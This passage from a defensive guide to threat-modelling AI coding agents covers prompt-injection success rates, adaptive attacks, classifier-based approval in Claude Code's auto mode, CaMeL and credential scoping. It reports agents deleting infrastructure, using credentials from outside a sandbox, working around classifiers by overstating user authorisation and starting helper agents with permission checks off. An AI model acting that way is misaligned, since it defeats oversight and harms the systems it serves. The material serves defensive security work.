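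The agent's firewall reduces the risk of data theft but doesn't eliminate it. According to GitHub's documentation, it restricts internet access to a list of approved sites only for processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the agent's environment. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall even where it applies.

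GitHub controls the repository, so it can firmly limit what an agent does there. It acknowledges that it has less control over where data goes once the agent can run arbitrary programs.

### The SANS and AWS guidance

The guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson is a chapter in the SANS Institute's 2026 eBook on cloud security. In a summary for AWS, Rittenhouse writes that every agent needs its own identity and temporary, limited credentials, and that each of its actions should be traceable to an authorisation. According to Help Net Security, the chapter also calls for unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. PocketOS had none of these protections except off-site copies, which it didn't know existed.

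The guidance treats default deny for each tool call as the most critical pattern. A policy engine checks what the call affects and how bad a mistake would be, and refuses any call that no rule allows. This suits agents with a few narrow tools, but a list of permitted tools blocks little if it includes a shell. The cloud provider's own default deny therefore matters most for the example agent.

If an agent misbehaves, the chapter recommends revoking its credentials, blocking its network traffic, disabling its tools and restricting its access to data, all at once. Automatic "circuit breakers" should suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. This could stop an agent partway through thousands of deletions, but it would come too late for a single request like the one at PocketOS. Detection also takes time to set up, since the guidance recommends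 collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules.

### The example agent's cloud and repository failures

Suppose the company now gives the example agent its own role in a staging account. The role can't change permissions, quotas or backup settings, and an organisation-wide rule stops anyone from making staging storage public. Production is in a second account, and its database refuses connections from the laptop and from staging. Every night, the company copies the staging and production databases to a locked vault in a third account. The agent's token is issued in the agent's own name and covers one repository, where changes to the main branch need approval from someone other than the engineer.

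The table applies when these policies contain no mistakes and the agent has no other credential. The laptop setup from the previous section is still in place.

| No. | Failure | Class | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Customer data leaves the company | Protected for public storage folders; reduced overall | The agent can still read staging data and contact public websites |
| 4 | A back door enters the company's code | Protected against merging without a second person; reduced otherwise | The reviewer has to notice the back door |
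| 5 | The agent damages another company repository | Protected | The token covers only one repository |
| 6 | The agent deletes the production database | Protected | Nobody has connected the accounts or opened the database to staging |
| 7 | The agent deletes or breaks staging | Reduced; permanent loss of backed-up data is protected | The latest copy is complete and people can restore it |
| 13 | The agent runs up a large cloud bill | Protected above a fixed amount; reduced below it | Quotas cover every paid resource the role can create |
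| 14 | Nobody can tell the agent's actions from the engineer's | Protected | Neither uses the other's credentials, and the logs are on |

Failure 6 now has two independent layers of protection. In the laptop setup, protection depended on the production password being absent from the project folder. Now, if a copy turns up there, the database will still refuse the connection. The company should test this by confirming that a connection attempt from staging fails. KodeKloud recommends running such tests automatically whenever someone changes the agent's permissions, because checking that permitted actions work won't reveal that the agent has gained too much access.

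The company could protect staging better if it were willing to slow the agent down. KodeKloud recommends giving the agent read-only cloud access and letting it write a Terraform plan, a saved list of proposed changes. A person reviews the plan, and a separate system with its own credentials applies exactly that version. The agent then can't delete staging resources or fix a broken deployment by itself. The engineer uses it partly for such fixes, so the company might reasonably keep the agent's direct access and rely on the nightly copies.

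## Controls that only reduce risk: model training, classifiers and human approval

With the strict laptop setup and the new cloud policies, the example agent can still leak customer records from staging, write a back door into the code or delete the staging database. It needs the same permissions for its legitimate work, so stopping these failures depends on the model itself, a second model that checks what the agent reads and does, or the engineer recognising a harmful action. All three make mistakes, and several tests have measured how often.

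### How often planted text works

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by planting instructions in the web pages and tool results of practice tasks, and rewarding the models for continuing with the user's task. They then attack the finished model and publish the results in a system card, the safety report released with the model.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The first three rows below come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes these results from Anthropic's July system card. The last row, which VentureBeat reported, is for an older model operating a computer through its graphical interface.

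| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |

An attacker with 15 attempts at Opus 5 is less likely to succeed than an attacker with one attempt at Sol. Repeated attempts help less than they would if each were independent. In that case, a 3.1% chance of success on one attempt would grow to about 38% over 15. Some attacks evidently fail however often the attacker repeats them.

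According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, although Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models can be less resistant to injection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes Haiku 5.5 as less resistant than larger Claude models on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operates a graphical interface. A team that switches its agent to a cheaper model may therefore be changing a security control.

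Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in tool results, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version and 2.94% against Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Luna in 43.9% of cases within 15 attempts, a much higher rate than against Sol. A real company's chance of a breach also depends on who attacks it and what the agent can reach, so these rates don't measure it.

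How an agent reads the web also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for the next version across 129 browser scenarios. The example agent fetches pages as text and works in a shell, so results from coding tests are more relevant to it. Opus 4.6, which did badly with a graphical interface, had a 0% attack success rate in coding.

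All these tests involve text from outsiders, so they don't cover the pasted prompt from Anthropic's internal exercise. In that exercise, the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own request, and the model carried them out 24 times in 25. Resistance to that kind of attack depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests from its user. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

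### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look much better than it is. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Some added warnings or markers to the prompt, and some retrained the model. Others used a separate filter to detect attacks, or planted a secret in the prompt and checked whether the model still handled it correctly.

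Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. They designed attacks for each defence, using automated search that repeatedly revised each attack based on the defence's response. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who beat every defence they faced.

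This happens because the attacker moves after the developer. A developer who tests against known attacks can keep adjusting the defence until those attacks fail, but a real attacker sees the finished defence and looks for a new way past it.

The study gave attackers more feedback than an outsider would get by posting comments on a company's repository and waiting. But an outsider can get some of this feedback by buying the same coding agent, practising on it privately and posting only a comment that worked. For the example agent, a test against adaptive attackers is therefore better evidence than one against a fixed list of attacks.

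Some vendors now test their models against adaptive attackers. Anthropic did this with Haiku 5.5 in coding and computer-use environments, and its resistance was close to that of the company's larger models. Schneier accepts that models are getting much better at blocking specific kinds of prompt injection, but maintains that nobody can prevent it in the general case.

### Models that go beyond their permissions

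Training also has to prevent harm that no outsider caused. The PocketOS agent searched for a token that would let it delete a storage volume without anyone suggesting it.

Anthropic tests for similar behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Anthropic measured how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

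| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows that training can change this behaviour a lot, and that a team's risk can depend heavily on which version it runs. Mythos 5.1 came out only three weeks before Opus 5.5, but its rate was about six times as high.

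The percentages probably overstate how often these models would break out of a sandbox in ordinary work, because most scenarios offered no legitimate way to finish. They could also understate it if the models behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

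Evidence from actual use is rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring of staff use caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task. Even at this low rate, a company whose agents produce a million completions a month could see dozens of such incidents.

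### A second model as reviewer

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "allow" and "block". Claude Code's auto mode uses classifiers in place of most approval prompts, and since August 2026 it has been the default on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. A probe scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the prompt but still passes the text on.
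2. The agent proposes an action. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without further checks.
3. For most other actions, including shell commands and web fetches, a fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast classifier blocks the action, a slower check with written reasoning decides whether it was right.
5. If the action stays blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

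The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue its way past the check, and the tool results so that planted text wouldn't reach the classifier directly.

Anthropic measured how often each stage wrongly blocked actions and how often it missed dangerous ones. The tests used 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

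| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast classifier and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic could have kept the lower miss rates, but only by blocking about one in 12 of an agent's ordinary actions. It chose the version that interrupts work less. A team with a production system at stake might reasonably have chosen the lower miss rates.

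The 17% figure is uncertain, because about nine misses out of 52 is consistent with a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, since all 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

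Outside tests of later versions had better results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the test attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

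Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Anthropic sells the product and paid for the evaluation, but a more important limitation is that the attacks had been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to beat auto mode. With auto mode turned off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models, so the test provides more evidence about the models' training than about the classifier.

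An adaptive attacker did better. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected that it had started hostile code and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup command.

Auto mode therefore only reduces risk, even with what Anthropic calls "hard denies". These are categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside server, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. The rule is absolute, but a model still has to recognise that a command falls under it. Edits inside the project skip the classifier, so auto mode does not prevent the sandbox escapes in which trusted software later acts on a file the agent wrote.

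### What people approve

Human approval is appealing because the engineer knows what they asked for, but the number of requests is a problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since a high approval rate is expected if most commands are harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than a single command.

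Many users have also stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. A threat model that lists "the engineer approves each command" as a control should therefore record whether the engineer's settings still require that approval.

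To test how well people spot danger, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. Auto mode judged the same commands.

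| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. They added very little as a backup, stopping only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading after many similar requests, explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate was low, so asking less often wouldn't by itself make people reliable reviewers.

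The setting was artificial in ways that could have raised or lowered the figure. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also obvious, whereas the actions that cause real accidents often look like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it wants customers to let its agents run for longer. Even so, if engineers working on their own systems caught such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 54% of them, still well below the classifier's rate.

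Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and because a model did the grading.

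This evidence doesn't cover careful reviewers who have only a few important decisions to make. Anthropic describes its auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It makes sense for the engineer to focus on rare actions with lasting effects, such as applying a plan that deletes cloud resources. The second person who reviews the example agent's code before a merge has an advantage over the testers, because that person sees a finished change and can take their time, but they can still miss a well-disguised back door.

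### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Training and classifiers do not fix the basic weakness that an agent chooses its next action after reading text an attacker may have written. Some designs prevent that text from influencing certain actions. Part of the injection risk then becomes protected, but the agent is less capable.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their example is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting, with his address and the document's name both in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles it like this:

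1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and document name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. A second model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no tools, so planted text in the notes can't make it do anything else.
4. The software keeps a record of where each value came from. Before it sends the document, it checks a policy on who may receive it, and it refuses or asks the user if the policy doesn't allow the address.

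The planning model never receives the notes, so they can't add a step to the program. An attacker could still change Bob's address to their own, so the software must also track where each value came from. Both protections work even if the second model treats all of the planted text as true.

CaMeL causes a fairly small drop in task completion on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings. It completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. The guarantee holds only if the software has no bugs, someone has written correct policies for every tool, and the user's request is trustworthy. It doesn't cover false statements in a summary or actions that the policies permit. If the policies trigger too many approval requests, users will again develop approval fatigue.

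The example agent would lose more than seven percentage points, because a coding agent chooses its next step by reading error messages, test output and documentation, and CaMeL's planner can't read any of them. The second model could write the bug fix and return it as a value, but anyone who had planted text in the documentation could then influence the code. The risk of the back door in failure 4 would therefore still only be reduced, although the planted text could no longer make the agent send customer data to an address the policy forbids.

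Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply a related idea to the list of tools. An agent asked to summarise an email doesn't need to send or delete one, so their system hides those tools until the task requires them and a trusted source, such as a confirmation from the user, has authorised their use. In their benchmark, this eliminated injected calls to the hidden high-risk tools, and the agents could still complete tasks that needed authorisation.

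The defence depends completely on where the authorisation comes from. It failed when Iyer and Babu let planted text forge the authorisation. The defence also requires software that refuses calls to hidden tools, and it doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after someone has properly authorised it. That last limit is serious for a coding agent, which needs its shell for almost every task.

### Meta's Rule of Two

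Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler design rule that needs no new software. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires some form of supervision, such as human approval. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but covers harmful changes as well as leaks. Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties as safe, even though an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

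The example agent has all three properties, and the rule's fallback would put its engineer in much the same position as the 1,053 testers. The company could follow the rule without relying on approvals by splitting the work between two virtual machines. A research session would read web pages and issues but have no credentials or project data. A working session would hold the code, the staging role and the repository token, and its network rules would allow connections only to the company's own services. Text planted on a web page could still mislead the research session, but that session would have nothing valuable to leak or delete.

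This protects staging data only if nothing the attacker wrote reaches the working session. If the working session reads a summary written by the research session, that summary can contain planted instructions. The company could limit the handover to something like a version number or a choice from a fixed list, or have the engineer read the research and write the next request in their own words. Either option gives up much of the convenience of an agent that looks things up while it works. The working session would also have to exclude third-party packages, or at least use only reviewed ones, because their code and documentation are outside text too.

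The working session could still delete the staging database by mistake, since that failure needs no outside text.

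## Unprotected risks: what is left open by choice, by scope or by oversight

Model training, classifiers and human reviewers give a company at least some defence against a leak or a deleted staging database, but it has no defence against some other failures. The company accepts some of these unprotected risks because the agent couldn't work without the exposure. The makers of a security tool have declared others outside its scope, and nobody else has taken responsibility for them. The rest are risks that nobody thought to list.

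How an analyst classifies a failure depends on whose controls they count. claude-sandbox can't stop a malicious push, so the tool alone leaves that failure unprotected. A company that runs it around a model trained to resist planted text faces a reduced risk of the same failure. Training has some effect on almost any failure that requires someone to persuade the model or the model to make a mistake. The failures that stay completely unprotected are mostly ones that bypass the model's judgement, such as a hostile package whose code runs as soon as the agent installs it.

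### Exposures the agent needs

claude-sandbox's developers close a route to a credential, or to control of the host machine, if they can do so without breaking Claude's job. That rule leaves two large exposures. One is the project folder, which Claude has to read. claude-sandbox tells users to keep secrets somewhere else instead of expecting the sandbox to hide them. Apache Magpie documents the same gap in its own setup: if an attacker knows that a project contains a secret, planted text can get the agent's file-reading tool to copy it into the prompt.

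The other is the repository token, which claude-sandbox calls its largest deliberate exposure. Claude needs it to push code, and the sandbox can't distinguish a wanted push from an unwanted one. *Your sandbox confines the process, not the token* (2026), by developers at Nav, Norway's labour and welfare administration, makes the same point. An agent can merge its own work without breaking any file or network rule, so the possible damage extends to everything the token gives access to.

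Harm within granted authority is harm that an agent causes using only permissions someone gave it, so every permission check passes. A company can't eliminate such harm without removing the permission, but it can narrow the permission.

| Change to the token | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limit it to one repository | Pushes to the company's other repositories | A back door in this one |
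| Let it expire after 7 to 30 days | Use of a stolen token after that date | Anything done before then |
| Leave out workflow rights | Edits to the files that define automated builds | Edits to the code and scripts that those builds run |
| Leave the token out of the session | Any push by the agent with that token | The engineer pushes the finished work, flaws included |

Suppose the old token covered 40 repositories for a year, and the new one covers a single repository for seven days. A thief who copied the old token on its first day could use it for up to 40 × 365 = 14,600 repository-days, compared with 7 for the new one. But a back door takes only one push, which both tokens allow, so the risk of a back door in that repository stays in the same class. Only leaving the token out changes that, and claude-sandbox has a setting to do so for sessions that don't need to push.

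According to claude-sandbox's *Scope credentials to the container; re-paste PATs on every rebuild*, the tool keeps the personal access token out of the shell's history but does not enforce its scope, so users have to limit the scope themselves. The tool also makes users paste the token in again whenever they rebuild the container, so that a token meant for one project isn't carried over to every other project.

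Nav filters the agent's commands. The filter blocks pushes to the main branch, along with about 60 GitHub subcommands that need a human, but allows pushes to other branches. An agent can bypass it by calling Git through its full file path, so Nav describes the filter as best-effort and relies on branch protection on the server as the real boundary.

Some of the risks that developers choose to leave open are avoidable. Nav's push filter at first only warned, because the developers wanted colleagues to adopt the tool, while its filter for other GitHub commands already blocked. Pushes could do more damage than those commands, and after an internal argument Nav made both filters block. claude-sandbox still makes a similar trade-off. It stores Claude's settings, skills and hooks in a folder that Claude can write to and that the user's other containers may share. Users don't have to set everything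 up again, but a steered session could leave instructions there that affect work on another project.

Months later, a team may be unable to tell whether it accepted an exposure or overlooked it. Nav addresses this by putting requests for extra permissions in a repository file. One of its own files contains a request for access to a Google cloud credential, the kind of file a sandbox is supposed to hide. The request has no effect until a developer accepts it, and any later edit to the file cancels the acceptance. Nav concedes that the request is uncomfortable, but argues that a reviewer will at least see it there.

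### Failures that vendors exclude

A vendor's scope statement is good evidence of what a product doesn't do, since vendors have little reason to invent weaknesses, but it can't show whether anyone else handles the failures it excludes.

OpenClaw is an agent platform people can control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Its *Security trust model* lists the kinds of security report the maintainers close without action. These include reports of prompt injection that doesn't also bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. For example, if text planted in an email causes an agent to delete files it has permission to delete, the maintainers don't count this as a vulnerability.

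OpenClaw's maintainers don't count prompt injection as a bug, but it can still cause harm, and they acknowledge the danger. They describe most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and they advise users to assume that the model can be manipulated. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* puts prompt injection among its top priorities.

NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance leaves the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. For example, an agent might wrongly report that a package is safe, and the engineer might then install it outside the sandbox. claude-sandbox excludes kernel exploits. It also excludes attacks by the developer, so it isn't designed to stop an employee from deliberately dismantling the sandbox.

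For each exclusion, a company needs to find out who else could cover the failure and whether they do.

| Excluded failure | Who excludes it | Who could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text misuses a permission that the agent has | OpenClaw | The model's developer, through training; the company, by narrowing the permission |
| Someone acts on misleading output | NVIDIA | The engineer, by checking the result independently |
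| Hostile code exploits the host's kernel | claude-sandbox | Whoever patches the machine; a virtual machine also helps |
| An employee deliberately misuses the agent | claude-sandbox | The company, through access limits and logs that the employee can't change |
| A third-party tool server is hostile | Anthropic, Apache Magpie | The company, by reviewing the server and its updates |

The last failure is the easiest to leave uncovered. Anthropic checks tool servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't audit their security. Apache Magpie tells users to audit their own. A company that mistakes the directory listing for a security review may install a server that nobody has audited. Even a careful review can go out of date, because the operator of a remote server can change what the server does after the company approves it.

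### Gaps between vendor, cloud provider and customer

OpenAI divides responsibility according to who runs the agent. A company that runs an agent on its own machines manages the credentials and access controls, while the model provider handles the data it receives. If a provider runs the whole platform, it secures the service, but the customer still decides what the agent may access. In both cases, OpenAI holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. AWS divides responsibility similarly for its tool server, which makes requests with the customer's credentials and permissions.

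These divisions make someone responsible for each component, but a failure can still occur when every component works as designed. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic attaches the customer's GitHub credential to each push and lets GitHub decide which branches the session may update. GitHub applies the customer's branch rules to the account behind that credential. If the account belongs to an administrator who is allowed to bypass the rules, the agent can push directly to the main branch. Anthropic documents this limitation, but a customer who has only checked that branch protection is on would miss it.

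The PocketOS deletion happened through such a gap. Railway's interface treated any valid token as an instruction to proceed, and Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts depended on this. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what else the token could do, according to The Daily WTF. Information Age reports that Crane calls such failures inevitable as long as AI firms build agents for live infrastructure without checking that the integrations are safe.

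A single company can have the same problem. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report about a 13-hour outage that followed an autonomous change by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon built the agent, ran the cloud and employed the engineers. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI", because someone had misconfigured a role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the outage affected one service, which tracks cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but objects that in this case an agent did.

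Amazon's explanation identifies a control that would have prevented the outage, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore the agent's part in it. By AWS's own reasoning about borrowed logins, a role acceptable for an engineer can be a mistake for an agent. The Decoder reports that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents, which suggests that it hadn't previously treated an agent's unreviewed change as a risk to guard against.

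### Does "out of scope" mislead users?

Vendors have to limit what they treat as a vulnerability. Nobody knows how to prevent injection completely, so if OpenClaw counted every successful injection, its list of vulnerabilities could never be empty, and real bypasses would be harder to find among the reports. OpenClaw already gives low priority to reports that don't demonstrate any impact, citing the volume of findings from AI-generated scans. claude-sandbox's developers argue that naming an exclusion is more honest than implying a promise they can't keep.

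Users may take "out of scope" to mean "safe". Many never read the scope statement, and a heading such as OpenClaw's "Not vulnerabilities by design" can reassure those who do. OpenClaw's pages also conflict on an important default. Its trust model describes an agent that runs commands on the host without asking for approval, whereas its security programme describes one that refuses unlisted commands unless the user approves them. The programme also states that "Nothing is out of scope", though this refers to parts of the product, not kinds of attack. The pages may describe different versions, but someone who read only the security programme could expect a protection that their installation lacks.

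Vendors are right to set limits on what they cover, but an exclusion is much more useful when it states what someone else must do about the risk. claude-sandbox's table does this in a column headed "Mitigation expected from you", with entries such as patching the kernel or checking which folders the container shares. A company can go down that column and assign each task to a named person. Any unassigned task leaves a risk unprotected, unless another control covers the failure.

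### Finding what nobody listed

Anthropic's account of how it contains its agents has four sections labelled "Risk we missed". Outsiders reported Claude Code's early loading of project settings and Cowork's uploads to an attacker's account. An internal red-team exercise exposed the danger of pasted prompts. A question from customers' security teams revealed the fourth problem, a blind spot that Cowork's virtual machine created for monitoring software.

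Incident reviews find omissions that have already caused visible harm. They are less effective when an agent causes harm within its granted authority, because the harm may leave nothing unusual to find. Anthropic notes that when planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Red-team tests can find a problem before an attacker does, but only if the testers think to try it. The tests can also create new exposures. After the pasted-prompt exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

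A third method is to work out each credential's worst permitted use, meaning the most damaging request that the system behind it would accept. For PocketOS's token, that was deleting the production data. The method doesn't require an incident or a skilled attacker, but someone has to read the credential's actual permissions, because its name and purpose can both mislead.

The actions available to a connector can change after it has been reviewed. OpenAI warns that an update can add a write action to a previously read-only connector, and recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

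### The example agent's unprotected risks

The example agent's repository token permits a worse action than any on the list of 14 failures. The agent can push a new branch without approval. Suppose the company's build server automatically tests every branch and also deploys finished code to production, using a stored production credential. If every job can access that credential, a changed test script on the new branch could use it to delete the production database. The server would run the script before anyone reviewed it.

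This reopens failure 6, which seemed to have two layers of protection, because neither layer covers the route from the repository through the build server. Removing the token's workflow rights would not close that route, because the attacker only has to change a script that the existing workflow runs.

A second check of the inventory reveals two more omissions. Source code is listed as an asset, but none of the listed failures covers its theft. The harness also needs a login for the model provider, which the inventory doesn't list as a credential. claude-sandbox includes Claude's login token in its table of deliberate exposures, so comparing the inventory with that table would have revealed the missing login.

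A hostile package could exploit all three omissions, because its code runs inside the virtual machine, where it can read the project, contact any public site and push through the proxy. The model's training makes some of these failures rarer when they start with planted text, but it does not affect package code that is already running. The table assumes that nobody vets packages.

| Failure | Why it is open | What would change its class |
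|---|---|---|
| A package sends staging data to a public site | Choice: the agent needs staging, the open web and new packages | Vetting packages reduces the risk; removing customer data from staging protects the records |
| Hostile code breaks through the hypervisor | Scope: the sandbox's developers leave the host to the user, and nobody has taken on patching it | Prompt patching reduces the risk |
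| The engineer relies on a false report that a backup works | Scope: the sandbox guidance leaves misleading output to the user, and nobody checks | A regular test restore reduces the risk |
| A package uses the build server to delete production data | Oversight | Giving the production credential only to jobs that run approved code |
| A package steals the source code | Oversight | Vetting packages reduces the risk |
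| A package steals the login for the model provider | Oversight | Adding the login outside the virtual machine, as the proxy does for the other credentials |

The first row also corrects the classification of failure 3, leaks of customer data. This failure was classed as reduced because of the model's training, but training reduces only the leaks that pass through the model.

The company should fix the build server first, because it offers a direct route to production that the company can close without taking anything away from the agent. Once the server releases the production credential only to approved code on the main branch, the agent can no longer delete the database this way on its own. An attacker would also have to get the hostile script past the second reviewer, which leaves a reduced risk.

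## Estimating what remains after controls

Risks in the same class can differ greatly in size. The reduced class includes both a classifier that misses 7% of attacks and a model that sends out the credentials in 24 of 25 tests. To decide which remaining risk to work on first, a company needs to estimate how large each one is. It can rate each risk on a short scale, which takes only informed judgement, or calculate its size from measured failure rates, which takes data and several assumptions.

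### Rating the routes to an outcome

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts a NIST risk assessment guide to agents. The analyst starts with a harmful outcome and asks the system's owners to rate its impact as low, moderate or high. The analyst then uses an attack tree to break the outcome into objectives that must all be achieved, each by one or more routes.

The analyst scores the tree in five steps:

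1. For each route, compare the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires. A mistake has no attacker, so the analyst rates how likely the mistake is to occur.
2. Rate how likely the route is to succeed against the existing controls, and combine the two ratings using a lookup table.
3. Within each objective, keep the highest rating, because an attacker will take the easiest route.
4. Across the objectives, keep the lowest rating, because all of them have to succeed.
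5. Count low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3, and multiply likelihood by impact.

As a formula, risk = impact × min(max(routes to objective 1), max(routes to objective 2), …). The result is between 1 and 9.

### Three outcomes on one workstation

Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to a developer who runs an online booking business and uses OpenClaw on a personal workstation. The agent has shell access, answers customer support email, takes instructions through Telegram and can write to the production database. All three outcomes below have a high impact.

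| Outcome | What starts it | Score before | Added control | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Hidden instructions in a support email | 9 | Container with no network access | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | Same | 9 | List of permitted email recipients, and cleaning of the agent's output | 3 |
| Corrupted booking records | A routine request from the developer | 6 | Read-only database role | 3 |
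| Overloaded database | Instructions planted in a web page | 9 | Limits on queries | 3 |

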